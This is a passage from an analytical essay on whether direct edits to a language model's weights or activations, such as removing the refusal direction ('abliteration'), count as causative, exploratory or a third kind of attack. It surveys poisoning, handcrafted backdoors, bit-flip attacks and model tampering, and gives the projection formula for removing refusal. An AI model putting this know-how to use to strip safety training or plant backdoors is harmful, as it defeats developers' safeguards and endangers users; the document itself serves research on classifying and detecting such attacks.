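The mathematics of causative attacks depends on the route too. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that accepts anything within a fixed distance, the radius, of the average of its training points. The attacker wants it to accept a particular intrusion that lies too far from the average. He adds points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the intrusion, and the average moves towards it each time the detector retrains. If the detector starts with $N$ ordinary points and the average has to move by $D$ times the radius, the number of points he must add is at least

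$M = N(e^{D} - 1)$

With 1,000 ordinary points and a distance of twice the radius, the attacker needs about 6,400 points, even if they know the detector's exact state and supply all the new data. An attacker who can write to the detector's file could enter a new centre and would need no points. Results about real filters also often state how much data an attacker needs. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could make the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. A direct edit requires access to none of the training data, however much damage it does.

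### Was data only the route open to a spammer?

The best reply is that the 2006 paper named training data because a spammer had no other way to reach the classifier. There is good evidence for this. The paper asks whether a malicious party can "send events to the IDS" (the intrusion detection system) that make it malfunction, which assumes an attacker on the outside. According to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), an attacker usually cannot get into an existing training database but may be able to supply new examples, for instance through websites that collect malware. Huang and colleagues likewise say that outsiders can usually only create malicious data.

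If so, data was just the available means, and the influence axis was meant to separate attackers who can change $f$ from those who cannot. Someone with access to the weights can change it. Supporters can also cite the 2010 paper's principle that it is better to overestimate an attacker's capabilities than to underestimate them. A definition that excluded stronger attackers because spammers were weak would fit badly with that principle.

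The historical claim is plausible, but the same group of researchers also gave data a more important role. Huang and colleagues did consider insiders, who might have access to more than the incoming mail, but the attack they suggested for future work had insiders alter benign examples, which is still an attack through data. Nelson's thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes how an attacker who manipulates the learner's environment could subvert the strengths of learning, such as its adaptability. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues said that they found causative attacks more compelling than exploratory ones partly because causative attacks are unique to machine learning. This suggests that the group saw a causative attack as one that exploits the system's ability to learn, which an edit to a finished model does not do.

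The principle of overestimating attackers does not settle whether direct edits are causative either. It appears in a passage about how much attackers know and whether they can control training data. A defender can assume that an attacker has full access to the weights without calling the use of that access causative. The historical reply explains why the Berkeley papers have no name for direct edits, but it gives little reason to call those edits causative.

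Another reply is that the edit uses training data. The refusal direction is calculated from averages over harmful and harmless instructions, which the attacker chooses and labels. The 2010 paper allows $H$ to be "any method of selecting a hypothesis", so perhaps this calculation is a further round of learning on data the attacker fully controls. But in the causative game the defender chooses $H$, and the attacker has to act through that method. Here the attacker chooses both the method and the data. A spammer who trains a lax filter on his own computer also chooses both, and that is hardly an attack on anyone's learning. The reply also fails for edits that need no examples, such as lowering the score for "watch" by hand.

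### Activation ablation and the meaning of $f$

The second step of the argument is less certain for activation ablation, which changes $f$ only if $f$ means the function a model computes and not its stored weights. Supporters can answer that the 2010 paper defines $f$ as a mapping from inputs to labels, which would make both edits causative.

This weakens the comparison with poisoning, however, because ablation ends when the attacker stops the program that performs it, and he can apply it to one conversation and not the next. It is also hard to say where the mapping begins. Suppose an attacker breaks into a mail server and installs a program that replaces common spam words with synonyms before each message reaches the filter. The program and filter together give different labels from the filter alone. If $f$ is the whole mapping from incoming mail to labels, this is a causative attack, even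 though the program does just what the exploratory spammer does by hand. Supporters could reasonably reply that $f$ includes only the filter's own calculations, which would make ablation causative but not the program. But they would then need to know where the attacker intervened as well as how the labels changed.

Defenders of this view could also limit their claim to orthogonalization, much as Iyer and colleagues put the two edits in different phases. Two attacks with identical results would then belong to different categories. This may be acceptable, because the influence axis describes what an attacker can do, and the ability to change a stored model is different from the ability to interfere with it while it runs.

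### Replacing the whole file

If any change to $f$ makes an attack causative, then replacing the whole model file must count too. An attacker could delete the SpamBayes scores and install a filter that passes everything, or swap a chat model for one that was never trained to refuse. The attacker wouldn't need to know anything about the original classifier, its training data or $H$. The same attack would work on a handwritten list of banned words, so it is not unique to machine learning.

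In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for something aimed at a learning system and "intrusion" for something aimed at a computer system, such as one that a detector protects. Breaking into a server to replace a file looks like an intrusion. But the distinction doesn't clearly rule it out as an attack, because the file belongs to the learning system and the paper's list of attacks' possible goals is open-ended.

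Supporters could accept that replacing the file is causative, since the victim ends up with a bad classifier either way. But "causative" would then cover any break-in that reaches the model, and would no longer be limited to the attacks that the Berkeley group thought were specific to learning systems.

A better reply narrows the first step, so that an attack is causative only if the attacker makes the new classifier by altering something the old one learned. Orthogonalization fits this definition well. The attacker has to measure the model's own activations to find the direction, and Arditi and colleagues found that the edited model keeps nearly all of its other abilities. Swapping the model file for another would not count, because the attacker uses nothing the old model learned.

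Keeping the other abilities cannot be part of the test, because a dictionary attack can ruin an entire spam filter and is still a standard example of a causative attack. The test would instead have to require that the new $f$ derive from the old one. Derivation is a matter of degree, since an attacker could change one score in the SpamBayes file, half of them, or all of them. The Berkeley papers contain no such requirement, and adding it would make the classification depend on how the attacker arrived at the new $f$, which the reading by effect was supposed to make irrelevant.

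## The view that direct edits are exploratory attacks

Under the 2010 definition, an exploratory attacker exploits misclassifications and does not affect training. A direct edit seems to meet both conditions. The developer has finished training a chat model by the time anyone orthogonalizes it, and the edit does not change the training data or the learning procedure $H$. The attacker exploits a weakness in the trained model, which is that refusal depends on one or a few directions that anyone with the weights can find.

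No author seems to have explicitly called direct edits exploratory. Iyer and colleagues come closest when they class activation steering and the ablation of refusal directions as inference-time attacks. The case for the view therefore has to rest on definitions of exploratory attacks, several of which suit it well. In their discussion of defences, Barreno and colleagues write that exploratory attacks "attempt to find vulnerabilities in the learned hypothesis", their term for $f$. Arditi and colleagues did this when they searched chat models for a direction that controls refusal, and they say such work helps researchers understand "existing model vulnerabilities". Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, define an exploratory attack as one that uses knowledge of the trained classifier to cause misclassifications without affecting the learning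 algorithm. This fairly describes what someone does when they measure a model's activations, calculate the refusal direction and remove it.

### How broad the category was

The Berkeley group used "exploratory" for more than probing, and seems to have applied it to every attack that does not go through training. In one of their 2010 examples, a spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge spam campaign. Bounced messages, holiday replies and angry answers then flood the victim's inbox until finding the legitimate mail takes too much work. The spammer hasn't probed the filter or disguised anything, but Barreno and colleagues call the attack exploratory because he has no influence over training. They put almost any denial-of-service attack in the same class.

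The 2011 wording can also be read to include edits. According to Huang and colleagues, exploratory attackers leave the training process alone and "use other techniques, such as probing the detector". Since probing is only an example, editing the detector could be another of these techniques. Their stated purpose is to discover information about the detector or its training data. Read strictly, this covers the search for a refusal direction but not its removal. But the exploratory attackers in the same paper include spammers who disguise their advertisements to reach the inbox, whether or not they learn anything about the filter, so the stated purpose can't be a strict requirement.

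The way researchers describe jailbreaks gives this view some further support. Arditi and colleagues call weight orthogonalization a "white-box jailbreak" and compare it with prompt attacks on HarmBench. They group it with the "general" jailbreaks, which apply the same method to every request, rather than those that need a new prompt each time. Prompt attacks are plainly exploratory, since the attacker only chooses what to send. If the edit is another way to get the same result, it seems natural to classify it as exploratory too.

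However, the label gives little information about how an attack works. The paper's introduction also lists fine-tuning, a form of training, among jailbreak attacks. Its review of earlier work describes jailbreak research as the study of getting around restrictions by modifying the input, and contrasts this with orthogonalization, which leaves the prompt unchanged and requires access to the weights. HarmBench scores only the model's output, so attacks that work in quite different ways can appear in one table.

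### From training data to the training stage

The Berkeley papers divide attacks by what the attacker can influence, but several later surveys divide them by when the attack happens. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a review of security and privacy in machine learning, use "exploratory attacks" as another name for attacks at inference. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, state the division by time most explicitly. They say that a causative attacker influences the model during training, and an exploratory attacker influences it during inference or testing. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, also class attacks in the prediction phase as exploratory. They summarise the Berkeley scheme as saying that an exploratory attack compromises the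 classification of new data "in real time".

For spam, dividing attacks by time gives the same answers as before, because we can infer what an outsider influenced from the stage he attacked. The change matters for direct edits. Someone who orthogonalizes a finished model influences it after training, so the attack is exploratory if timing is all that counts. Activation ablation fits the exploratory category even better, because it interferes with the model's calculations as each request arrives.

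This reading has three advantages. If training has a definite end, every attack comes before or after it, so every attack is either causative or exploratory. The reading also puts orthogonalization and ablation, which can produce identical outputs, in the same category. Finally, it does not require settling whether $f$ means the stored weights or the function they compute, a question that causes trouble for the view that edits are causative.

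But training does not always have a definite end. If a spam filter retrains every weekend, someone who lowers its score for "watch" on a Wednesday acts after one round of training and before the next. The timing test is also too broad, since it would classify replacing the whole model file as exploratory, even though that exploits no weakness in what the model learned.

The surveys don't apply the stages strictly. Machado and colleagues describe an attacker who sends images to a model and uses its outputs to build a substitute model, and they call this the most common exploratory attack. In their next subsection, they call creating a substitute model a causative attack. Xiong and colleagues say an attack is causative when someone creates a model with a hidden backdoor and publishes it for others to build into their own systems. This resembles publishing an orthogonalized model, but they treat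 backdoors as a type of poisoning, and editing a finished model isn't poisoning.

### Reading the model and changing it

These surveys also exclude changing the model from what an attacker can do at inference. Papernot and colleagues write that attackers at this stage cannot "tamper with the model parameters". These attackers differ in how much access they have to the model's internals, but none can modify those internals. According to Xiong and colleagues, an exploratory attack "does not tamper with the targeted model", and the attacker can manipulate only input samples. Biggio and colleagues list a classifier's parameters among the things an attacker may know, but define the attacker's capability as control over training and testing data.

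This agrees with the exploratory game, in which the defender controls $f$ and the attacker chooses the evaluation data $E$. Even the Berkeley group's broadest example, the spammer who floods an inbox, fits the game in this respect, because the spammer leaves the victim's filter unchanged. Orthogonalization, however, replaces the language model's weights.

The term "white-box" can describe both attacks that only use information about a model and attacks that also change it. Papernot and colleagues use it for an attacker who has information about the model. In their example, someone could reverse engineer the weights of a compressed model that a company has installed on smartphones. The attacker can then use the weights to find inputs the model will misjudge, but the model stays the same. The white-box jailbreak of 2024 requires the ability to change the weights as well as read them.

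Supporters could answer that the surveys only describe the attacks known at the time, and that "does not tamper" was never meant to exclude anything. This is possible, but Papernot and colleagues did consider an adversary who controls the model itself by tampering with the learning algorithm. They call this attack "logic corruption" and place it in the training phase. Because they still describe attackers at inference as unable to change the model, the restriction is unlikely to be an oversight.

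### Activations as a second input

A better reply accepts that an exploratory attacker can change only the input, and argues that activations are a kind of input. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, provides the most precise basis for this argument. Fort treats a language model as two functions, divided just after the embedding layer. The first, $f_{\text{before}}$, turns a text $S$ into activations, and the second, $f_{\text{after}}$, turns the activations into a prediction. The attacker adds a perturbation $P$ between them, and the model computes

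$f_{\text{after}}(f_{\text{before}}(S) + P)$

Both functions stay the same, and only the input to $f_{\text{after}}$ changes. Fort compares this to altering an image's pixels before a classifier processes it, which is a standard exploratory attack.

The exploratory game needs only a small change to include this. Each evaluation item becomes a text and a vector. Ordinary users always send a vector of zeros, and the attacker sends a nonzero one. The attacker has then chosen unusual evaluation data, and the defender's $f$ stays fixed.

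Fort's experiments give some reason to treat text and activations as similar channels. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, an attacker who controlled a single token's activations could dictate up to about 100 tokens of output. Changing the text was much less effective. In a 70-million-parameter model, the attacker had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token, but needed to control only about 1/24 of one token's activations to do the same.

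Most of this gap comes from how much more information the activations can carry. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives the attacker about 16 bits of control. If each token has 512 activations and the computer stores each one in 16 bits, changing them gives the attacker 8,192 bits. Fort found that, per bit of control, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other in strength.

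Some systems also accept activations from outside. Fort points to models that handle both text and images, which insert an encoded picture among the text activations, and to retrieval systems that pass encoded documents to the model without turning them into tokens. Someone who supplies a doctored picture can control some of the model's activations without access to its weights or the computer it runs on, which is an exploratory attack by any of the definitions.

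Someone making this reply can also point to how security researchers already use the word "input". Papernot and colleagues discuss attackers who alter the feature values a model works on and attackers who can alter only the physical object that a camera or other sensor records. They treat both as manipulating the model's input, even though software may have computed the features from raw data. Each layer of a neural network likewise works on numbers that earlier layers computed, so the activations at one layer could be called the input to the rest of the network.

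### How far the reply reaches

This account fits a fixed vector added at run time fairly well. The attacker can choose the vector in advance, add it during one conversation and leave it out of the next. The account fits ablation less well, because the amount that ablation subtracts depends on the model's current activations. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the attacker must add (−3.6, −4.8) to remove a component of 6, but (−1.2, −1.6) to remove a component of 2. The attacker must therefore read the stream and calculate a new vector for every token at every layer, which is more like running an extra program inside the model than sending it an input.

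A recent mathematical result also limits the reply, because it implies that steering is more than a shortcut to a state that a user could have reached by typing. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt can produce the same internal state as steering. They illustrate the result in three widely used language models.

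This doesn't show that activations are not an input, since a photograph is an input and no typed sentence exactly reproduces its activations either. The proof also concerns internal states, so a prompt might still lead to the same answer. At least one known jailbreak suffix works partly by suppressing the refusal direction. But the proof weakens the claim that steering exploits an existing weakness. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts. The weakness that steering exposes may matter only when an attacker can already change the model's activations.

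A harder problem is deciding where the input ends and the model begins. Fort divides the model before the first layer, but it could also be divided after the tenth layer or the last. SpamBayes combines the scores of a message's words into a total, then compares the total with two thresholds to decide whether the message is spam, legitimate or uncertain. Suppose an attacker overwrites the total just before this comparison. If the comparison alone counts as the classifier, he has only given it an unusual input. Almost any tampering with a running program could similarly be described as input to the remaining steps.

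The doctored picture avoids this problem because the developer built the system to accept pictures. A chat model normally doesn't accept input in the middle of its residual stream. To steer it there, the attacker must change numbers that the model computed from the user's text. Calling those numbers "input" stretches the word to include the model's internals.

Weight orthogonalization does not fit even this broader meaning of input. After the attacker edits the weights, users send the model only ordinary text. The unedited model would refuse some of the same requests, so the difference must be in the model. Supporters could point out that changing a bias has the same effect as adding a fixed vector to every text, which makes the new bias look like a permanent input. They might even count the weights as input, because the software that runs a model reads them from a file, just as it reads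 the prompt. $f$ would then be only the software, which no edit to the weights can change. But this would make every causative attack exploratory. A spammer who mistrains a filter would also have changed only its input, because data poisoning works by changing the weights that the software later reads.

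## The view that attacks on the model itself form a third category

Causative and exploratory attackers both act through data. In the games Barreno and colleagues described in 2010, "the attacker alters or selects data" and the defender chooses a training procedure. Someone who orthogonalizes a chat model edits the model directly, without contributing to its training data or needing to disguise a request. The influence axis describes what an attacker can affect, and neither of its categories includes the model itself.

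This view is consistent with the best evidence for both of its rivals. The edit changes the classifier, which makes it look causative, but leaves training alone, which makes it look exploratory. Fitting the edit into either of the older categories would require redefining that category, and adding a third avoids this. With three kinds of influence, the axes give twelve classes of attack, which fits the "at least eight" that Barreno and colleagues claimed.

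*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) similarly contrasts weight edits, which change the stored model that later runs depend on, with input attacks, which supply the content of a single run.

### Attacks on weights before language models

Researchers who worked mainly on image classifiers noticed the gap years before anyone removed a refusal direction. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) pointed out that work on adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to cause errors, had considered only changes to inputs. They asked whether small changes to a trained network's weights could do similar harm. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) put "non-poisoning-based" backdoors, in which the attacker changes a network's weights or structure without training it, in a separate class.

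Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, argued most directly that earlier work took too narrow a view of how a backdoor can get into a model. In their scenario, a company sends its training data and instructions to an outside supplier, who trains a model and returns it. Earlier work assumed that a dishonest supplier would have to poison the training data or the training code to add a backdoor. Hong and colleagues argued that he can instead write one into the weights himself.

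Their attacker knows the model's design and all its weights. He doesn't need the training data, only a few similar examples. The team changed weights and biases so that a small pattern in an image would make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Across four image datasets, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by about 3%. On one of the datasets, the attack succeeded every time with 50 sample images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 training examples to do about as well.

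Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, considered an attacker who reaches the model after it is running on a device. The device stores the weights as bits in memory, and certain physical techniques can flip chosen bits. The attacker knows the model's design, its weights and where each weight is stored. He can flip any bit and has a few ordinary samples, but he cannot change the training data or process. In one test on a compressed image classifier, he needed about seven flips on average to make the model misclassify one chosen image. The attack succeeded every time, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.09%.

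Bai and colleagues distinguish three types of attack. Adversarial attacks modify test samples at inference, backdoor attacks modify training data during training, and weight attacks modify the model's parameters during deployment. They thought weight attacks deserved separate study partly because neither the provider nor the user is likely to notice an attack that does not alter the training data. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, name the same three as the main types of attack, but organise their survey of defences by five stages in a system's life, from pre-training to inference. The two papers share an author, so the survey does not independently support the division.

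### Weight surgery

The closest forerunner of weight orthogonalization comes from face recognition. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes a method called "weight surgery", in which the attacker can edit only the model's last layer, and only after training. He has some pictures of the people he is targeting but no other data, and he does not know whom the system will later have to recognise. He is not allowed to compute gradients or run any optimisation.

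Zehavi and colleagues wanted an attack that would work where the known ones would not. Attacks at inference don't change the model, but they require the attacker to edit a picture or wear something odd, which a border guard might ask him to remove. Most backdoor attacks rely on poisoned training examples, and many also need a visible trigger. Zehavi and colleagues compared poisoning to working through a network's digestive system, because the attacker feeds it examples and training turns them into weights. They compared editing the weights directly to surgery.

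The model they attacked turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers and treats two pictures as the same person if their lists point in nearly the same direction. To hide someone, the attacker averages the lists for that person's pictures and removes the component along that average from everything the last layer produces. The person's lists then point in many different directions, so the model no longer matches the pictures. When the team did this for each of ten celebrities, the model failed to match two pictures of the same celebrity at least 97% of the time.

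To make two people look alike, the attacker takes the difference between their averages and removes the component along that. Pictures of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson then matched 98.47% of the time. This is nearly the same calculation as the one that removes refusals. In the earlier example with two numbers per token, the harmful average was (5, 7), the harmless average was (2, 3) and the direction $r$ was (0.6, 0.8). Removing the component along $r$ gives:

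- harmful: (5, 7) − 8.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12)
- harmless: (2, 3) − 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12)

The two averages become identical, as the two actors' averages do. In both cases the attacker can make the change permanent with the formula $W' = W - r(r^{T}W)$. However, Zehavi and colleagues scaled the averages to equal length before subtracting them, and stretched the result to keep the merged faces close together. They also edited only one matrix, while an exact refusal edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream.

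So a description of the operation, which stated explicitly that the attacker cannot affect training, was published a year before Arditi and colleagues applied it to refusal. But Zehavi and colleagues classed their method as a backdoor attack, a category that also includes poisoning, so there was less agreement on what to call the capability than on its existence.

### Model tampering and parameter modification

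The broadest current term for attacks on a language model itself is "model tampering". Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, use it for attacks that modify a model's weights or its latent (internal) activations. They contrast these with input-space attacks, which use only prompts. They want the term because most tests of dangerous behaviour use prompts, but people who download a model can do more than prompt it. Even for a model that stays on its developer's servers, the worst behaviour found with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst it could do. Che and colleagues therefore tested models with both kinds of attack.

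This definition covers both weight orthogonalization and activation ablation, whichever meaning of $f$ one prefers.

In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hanbin Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) offer a narrower class. They reviewed 272 papers and divided jailbreaks first by whether the attacker can reach the model's internals (white-box) or can use only its public interface (black-box). They then split white-box attacks into those that modify the model and those that only use its internals to write better prompts.

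The attacks that modify the model fall into four groups: malicious fine-tuning, parameter modification, disabling safety mechanisms and inserting backdoors. Parameter modification means "precise, localized edits to weights, activations, or representations" that weaken safety training. The name is slightly inaccurate, since activations are not parameters. Orthogonalization is also "localized" only in the sense that it concerns one direction, since it edits matrices throughout the model. Still, the class fits direct edits well and separates them from fine-tuning. Hanbin Hong and colleagues let one attack have several labels, though, so removing refusals could also count as disabling a safety mechanism. They proposed the class as one branch of a scheme for jailbreaks, not as an alternative to "causative" and "exploratory".

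*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) comes closer to adding a third value to the influence axis, alongside causative and exploratory. It lists poisoning, "direct parameter manipulation" and inference-time attacks as separate types, and defines inference-time attacks as attacks on a model whose weights are frozen. Orthogonalization fits the second type, direct parameter manipulation. Ablation does not clearly fit any of the three, because it leaves the weights frozen but does not work through the prompt.

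### A third game

The version below extends the Berkeley games to cover an attacker who edits the model. It is new and unpublished, and it changes the exploratory game as little as possible.

1. The defender chooses the learning procedure $H$.
2. The attacker chooses an editing procedure, $A_M$.
3. A training set $X$ comes from $P_T$, which the attacker does not control, and training produces $f = H(X)$.
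4. The attacker turns the classifier into another one, $f' = A_M(f)$.
5. The evaluation data $E$ come from a distribution $P_E$, which the attacker does not control either.
6. The players add up the cost, $\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f'(x), y)$.

The older games have no equivalent of step 4. The defender chose $H$ to produce a good $f$, but the cost depends on $f'$. For orthogonalization, $f'$ is the model with its new weights. For ablation, it is the original model together with the program that changes its activations.

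An attacker who edits the model might also choose the evaluation data, as the causative attacker may do in the 2010 game. In a second attack by Bai and colleagues, the attacker flips bits in memory and designs a trigger to add to the images he wants the model to misclassify. For such an attack, step 5 would use $A_E$ as before. Leaving $A_E$ out shows what the edit can achieve alone.

As it stands, the game is too easy for the attacker. An integrity attacker can choose $f'(x) = 0$ for every $x$, where 0 means "harmless", which makes every harmful input a false negative. An availability attacker can choose $f'(x) = 1$ for every $x$ and block everything. Neither needs to know anything about $f$, and the defender's choice of $H$ has no effect on the result. The game therefore cannot be used to show that one learning procedure is more secure than another.

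Hong and colleagues saw the same difficulty in practice. An attacker who alters a picture might be able to change 1,024 pixels by at most 3% each, while one who edits a network can change millions or billions of weights by any amount, and a large enough network can approximate essentially any function. They concluded that their attack had more in common with malicious code hidden in a program than with the rest of adversarial machine learning.

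This might suggest that the third category is just ordinary computer crime. But the causative game is also trivial if the attacker has no limits. Barreno and colleagues write that if he controls all the training data, it is hard to see how the learner could learn anything useful. They concentrate on attackers who control some of it, and ask how much is enough. One result they cite, by Kearns and Li, concerns a learner that must misjudge at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new examples. In general, an attacker can prevent this if he controls at least the following share of the training examples:

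$\beta = \dfrac{\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$

For an error rate of 10%, that is one example in eleven. A result like this requires a measure of the attacker's power, and the third game needs one too.

### Which limits make the game informative

Work on weight attacks often limits the size of the change. Bai and colleagues allow at most $k$ flipped bits, because physically flipping bits takes time and can leave traces. Garg and colleagues allow only a small change to each weight. Neither limit suits orthogonalization. Subtracting $r(r^{T}W)$ normally changes almost every number in $W$, so a strict limit on the number of changes would forbid the edit, even though it simply moves every column along a single direction. Someone who has downloaded a model also has no reason to keep changes to a minimum.

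Compute is another possible limit. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which is a claim about an attacker with a certain budget. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A count of training steps also doesn't measure resistance to an edit that uses none. Even a strict limit on all computation would not stop the attacker from choosing $f'(x) = 0$, which requires almost none.

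Limits on knowledge fail in the same way, because an attacker can replace $f$ without knowing anything about it. They can matter when he wants to keep most of the model intact. Zehavi and colleagues gave their attacker no pictures of the people he was not targeting, but the model's accuracy on those people still usually fell by less than 0.05%.

The most useful limit for a chat model is on lost capability. Let $U$ be a model's score on tests of general ability, and let the attacker use only edits for which

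$U(f) - U(f') \le \delta$

where $\delta$ is the largest loss he will accept. This would do little to protect a spam filter, since a filter that passes everything still delivers all the legitimate mail. A chat model has to do more than sort requests. If it answered everything with the same sentence, it would never refuse, but it would be useless.

With this limit, the choice of $H$ matters again. A developer could look for a training method that ties refusal so closely to other abilities that removing refusal damages them. Orthogonalization barely lowered most scores in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, so it would usually stay within even a small $\delta$. Ablation did more damage in the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, and most of those edits would exceed a strict $\delta$. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) also measured both safety and usefulness, for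 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

The capability limit isn't sufficient by itself. If another model is just as capable and never refuses, the attacker can use it instead. The game must then also limit his compute or access, so that he can't train or obtain a substitute.

### The other two axes

A third kind of influence would leave the taxonomy's other two axes unchanged. Barreno and colleagues say that the influence axis determines the sequence of moves in the game, while the other two determine the shape of the cost function. The third game adds a move but keeps the same cost function.

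Removing the refusal direction is still an indiscriminate integrity violation, and adding it is still an indiscriminate availability violation. There are targeted examples of both in face recognition, so attacks on the model itself can be targeted or indiscriminate, and can violate integrity or availability in either case.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Hiding one wanted person from an airport's cameras | Stopping a door from recognising one employee |
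| Indiscriminate | Removing the refusal direction | Adding the refusal direction |

The airport case comes from Zehavi and colleagues. The door case is a variation that shows the same edit can violate either goal, depending on whether the system is meant to catch the person or let them in.

Some availability attacks on weights do not involve false positives. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes bit flips that interfere with the signal a language model uses to end its answers, so the model keeps running and wastes computing time. This is also an availability violation, because the 2010 definition covers denial of service in general, not only the usual kind caused by false positives.

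### Target or method

The term "model tampering" covers fine-tuning as well as edits made without training. Three of the six tampering attacks that Che and colleagues tested were forms of fine-tuning. Of the others, one perturbed the embeddings, one perturbed the activations, and one pruned the weights by setting some of them to zero. Bai and colleagues also count some earlier methods that retrain the model as weight attacks. A third category could be defined by its target, the model's weights and activations, or by its method, editing without training.

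The influence axis concerns what an attacker can affect, which is a reason to classify attacks by their target. Anyone who can overwrite a model's weights can fine-tune it or orthogonalize it, so a defender assessing what such an attacker can do has to consider both.

But a category defined by target can overlap with the causative one. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by submitting examples. A customer who submits harmful examples controls training data, and the company then trains the model on them. This meets the 2010 definition of a causative attack, yet Che and colleagues count models with such services among those exposed to tampering. Poisoning also changes the weights, so the categories stay separate only if "target" means what the attacker changes directly. The customer's attack is causative because he changes only the data. Someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes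 it himself writes the new weights, so his attack belongs in the third category. In the third game, $A_M$ can therefore include gradient training, as long as the attacker runs it.

Defining the category by method would follow Hanbin Hong and colleagues, who list malicious fine-tuning and parameter modification separately. This picks out direct edits more neatly, but it is hard to say where training begins. Zehavi and colleagues ruled out optimisation entirely. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find a refusal direction while the model's weights stayed frozen. Bai and colleagues chose which bits to flip by minimising

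$\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$

where $L_1$ measures how far the model is from making the error the attacker wants, $L_2$ measures the errors it makes on other inputs, and the $\lambda$s set their relative importance. Fine-tuning a model to misbehave also means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss. If flipping bits in this way is a direct edit, the reason for excluding fine-tuning has to be the particular algorithm, which tells us little about the attacker's influence.

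Timing would be no clearer as a criterion. Bai and colleagues' attacker acts while the model is deployed, and Zehavi and colleagues' attacker acts before deployment. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses "deployment-time" differently, for attacks on updates, configurations and the points where a model connects to other systems. It places harmful fine-tuning in training time.

The third game does not cover an attack on a model's starting weights. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, rearranged a network's random weights before training. The network then trained on clean data, but its accuracy on handwritten digits reached only about 50%, when it would normally exceed 98%. By damaging the starting point, this attacker makes $H$ produce a bad $f$ rather than replacing $f$ with $f'$. Like the malicious participant in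 federated learning, he alters the training without altering the data. A category defined by target still seems to include him, because he changes weights directly.

The three categories therefore cover every attack only if the third also includes attacks on untrained models. If the third category covers only attackers who directly change the weights or activations of a trained model, it matches the third game and stays separate from the two older categories. It then includes both orthogonalization and ablation, but also any fine-tuning an attacker does on his own copy of the model.

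## The view that the category depends on where and on whose system the edit is made

A category for attacks on the model itself includes both a hobbyist who edits a downloaded copy and an intruder who alters a model on a hospital's server. Both change the weights directly, possibly in exactly the same way. Someone could object that this grouping ignores whose system has changed and who is worse off, which are usually the most important questions in security.

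The Berkeley games give this objection some support, because they require a defender who both chooses the learning procedure $H$ and is harmed by errors. The owner of a spam filter is clearly the defender, since the owner chooses the filter, runs it and suffers when it fails. But one company may train a language model, another may run it, a third party may type the requests, and a harmful answer may hurt someone who has never used it. We can't say whose classifier the attacker has influenced until we know which of them is the defender.

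Whether an edit comes "after training" depends on whose training we mean. Suppose someone orthogonalizes a chat model's weights, and a company then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on its own records. The edit came after the developer's training but before the company's, so it changed what was a finished model for the developer and a starting point for the company. For the company, the edit resembles what Grosse and colleagues did when they rearranged a network's initial weights.

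### Two threat models for one function

Yamaguchi and colleagues assign activation ablation and weight orthogonalization different threat models even though the two have the same effect. They mention this in one sentence of an appendix and use the two interchangeably in their experiments, so the argument for treating them differently has to come from comparing the methods themselves.

The two edits differ first in how long the attacker needs access. To ablate activations, he must control the software that runs the model whenever he wants the effect, whereas he can orthogonalize the weights by changing the file once. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker who replaces a model file before it reaches its users. He could be a dishonest maintainer, someone who has taken over a publisher's account, or someone who intercepts the download. He never sees his victims' prompts,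 the model's answers or its activations. Ablation would be useless to him unless he also supplied the software.

Activation ablation and weight orthogonalization can also affect different people. An attacker can limit ablation to chosen conversations, while an edited weight file affects everyone who runs that copy of the model, but not people who run other copies.

Inspecting the weights would reveal orthogonalization but not ablation, which leaves the stored file unchanged. An exact orthogonalization should be visible even to someone who doesn't have the original file, because the columns of every edited matrix are perpendicular to the same direction. In the earlier example, the columns (2, 1) and (0, 5) pointed different ways, but the edited columns (0.8, −0.6) and (−2.4, 1.8) lie along one line. Ordinary training is unlikely to make the columns in every layer perpendicular to the same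 direction.

Published models do not always leave such a clear trace. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examines two models whose publishers had removed refusals, both under the popular name "abliteration". The paper compares the refusal direction of each model with that of its original. If the cosine similarity between two directions of length 1 is $c$, the distance between them is

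$\sqrt{2 - 2c}$

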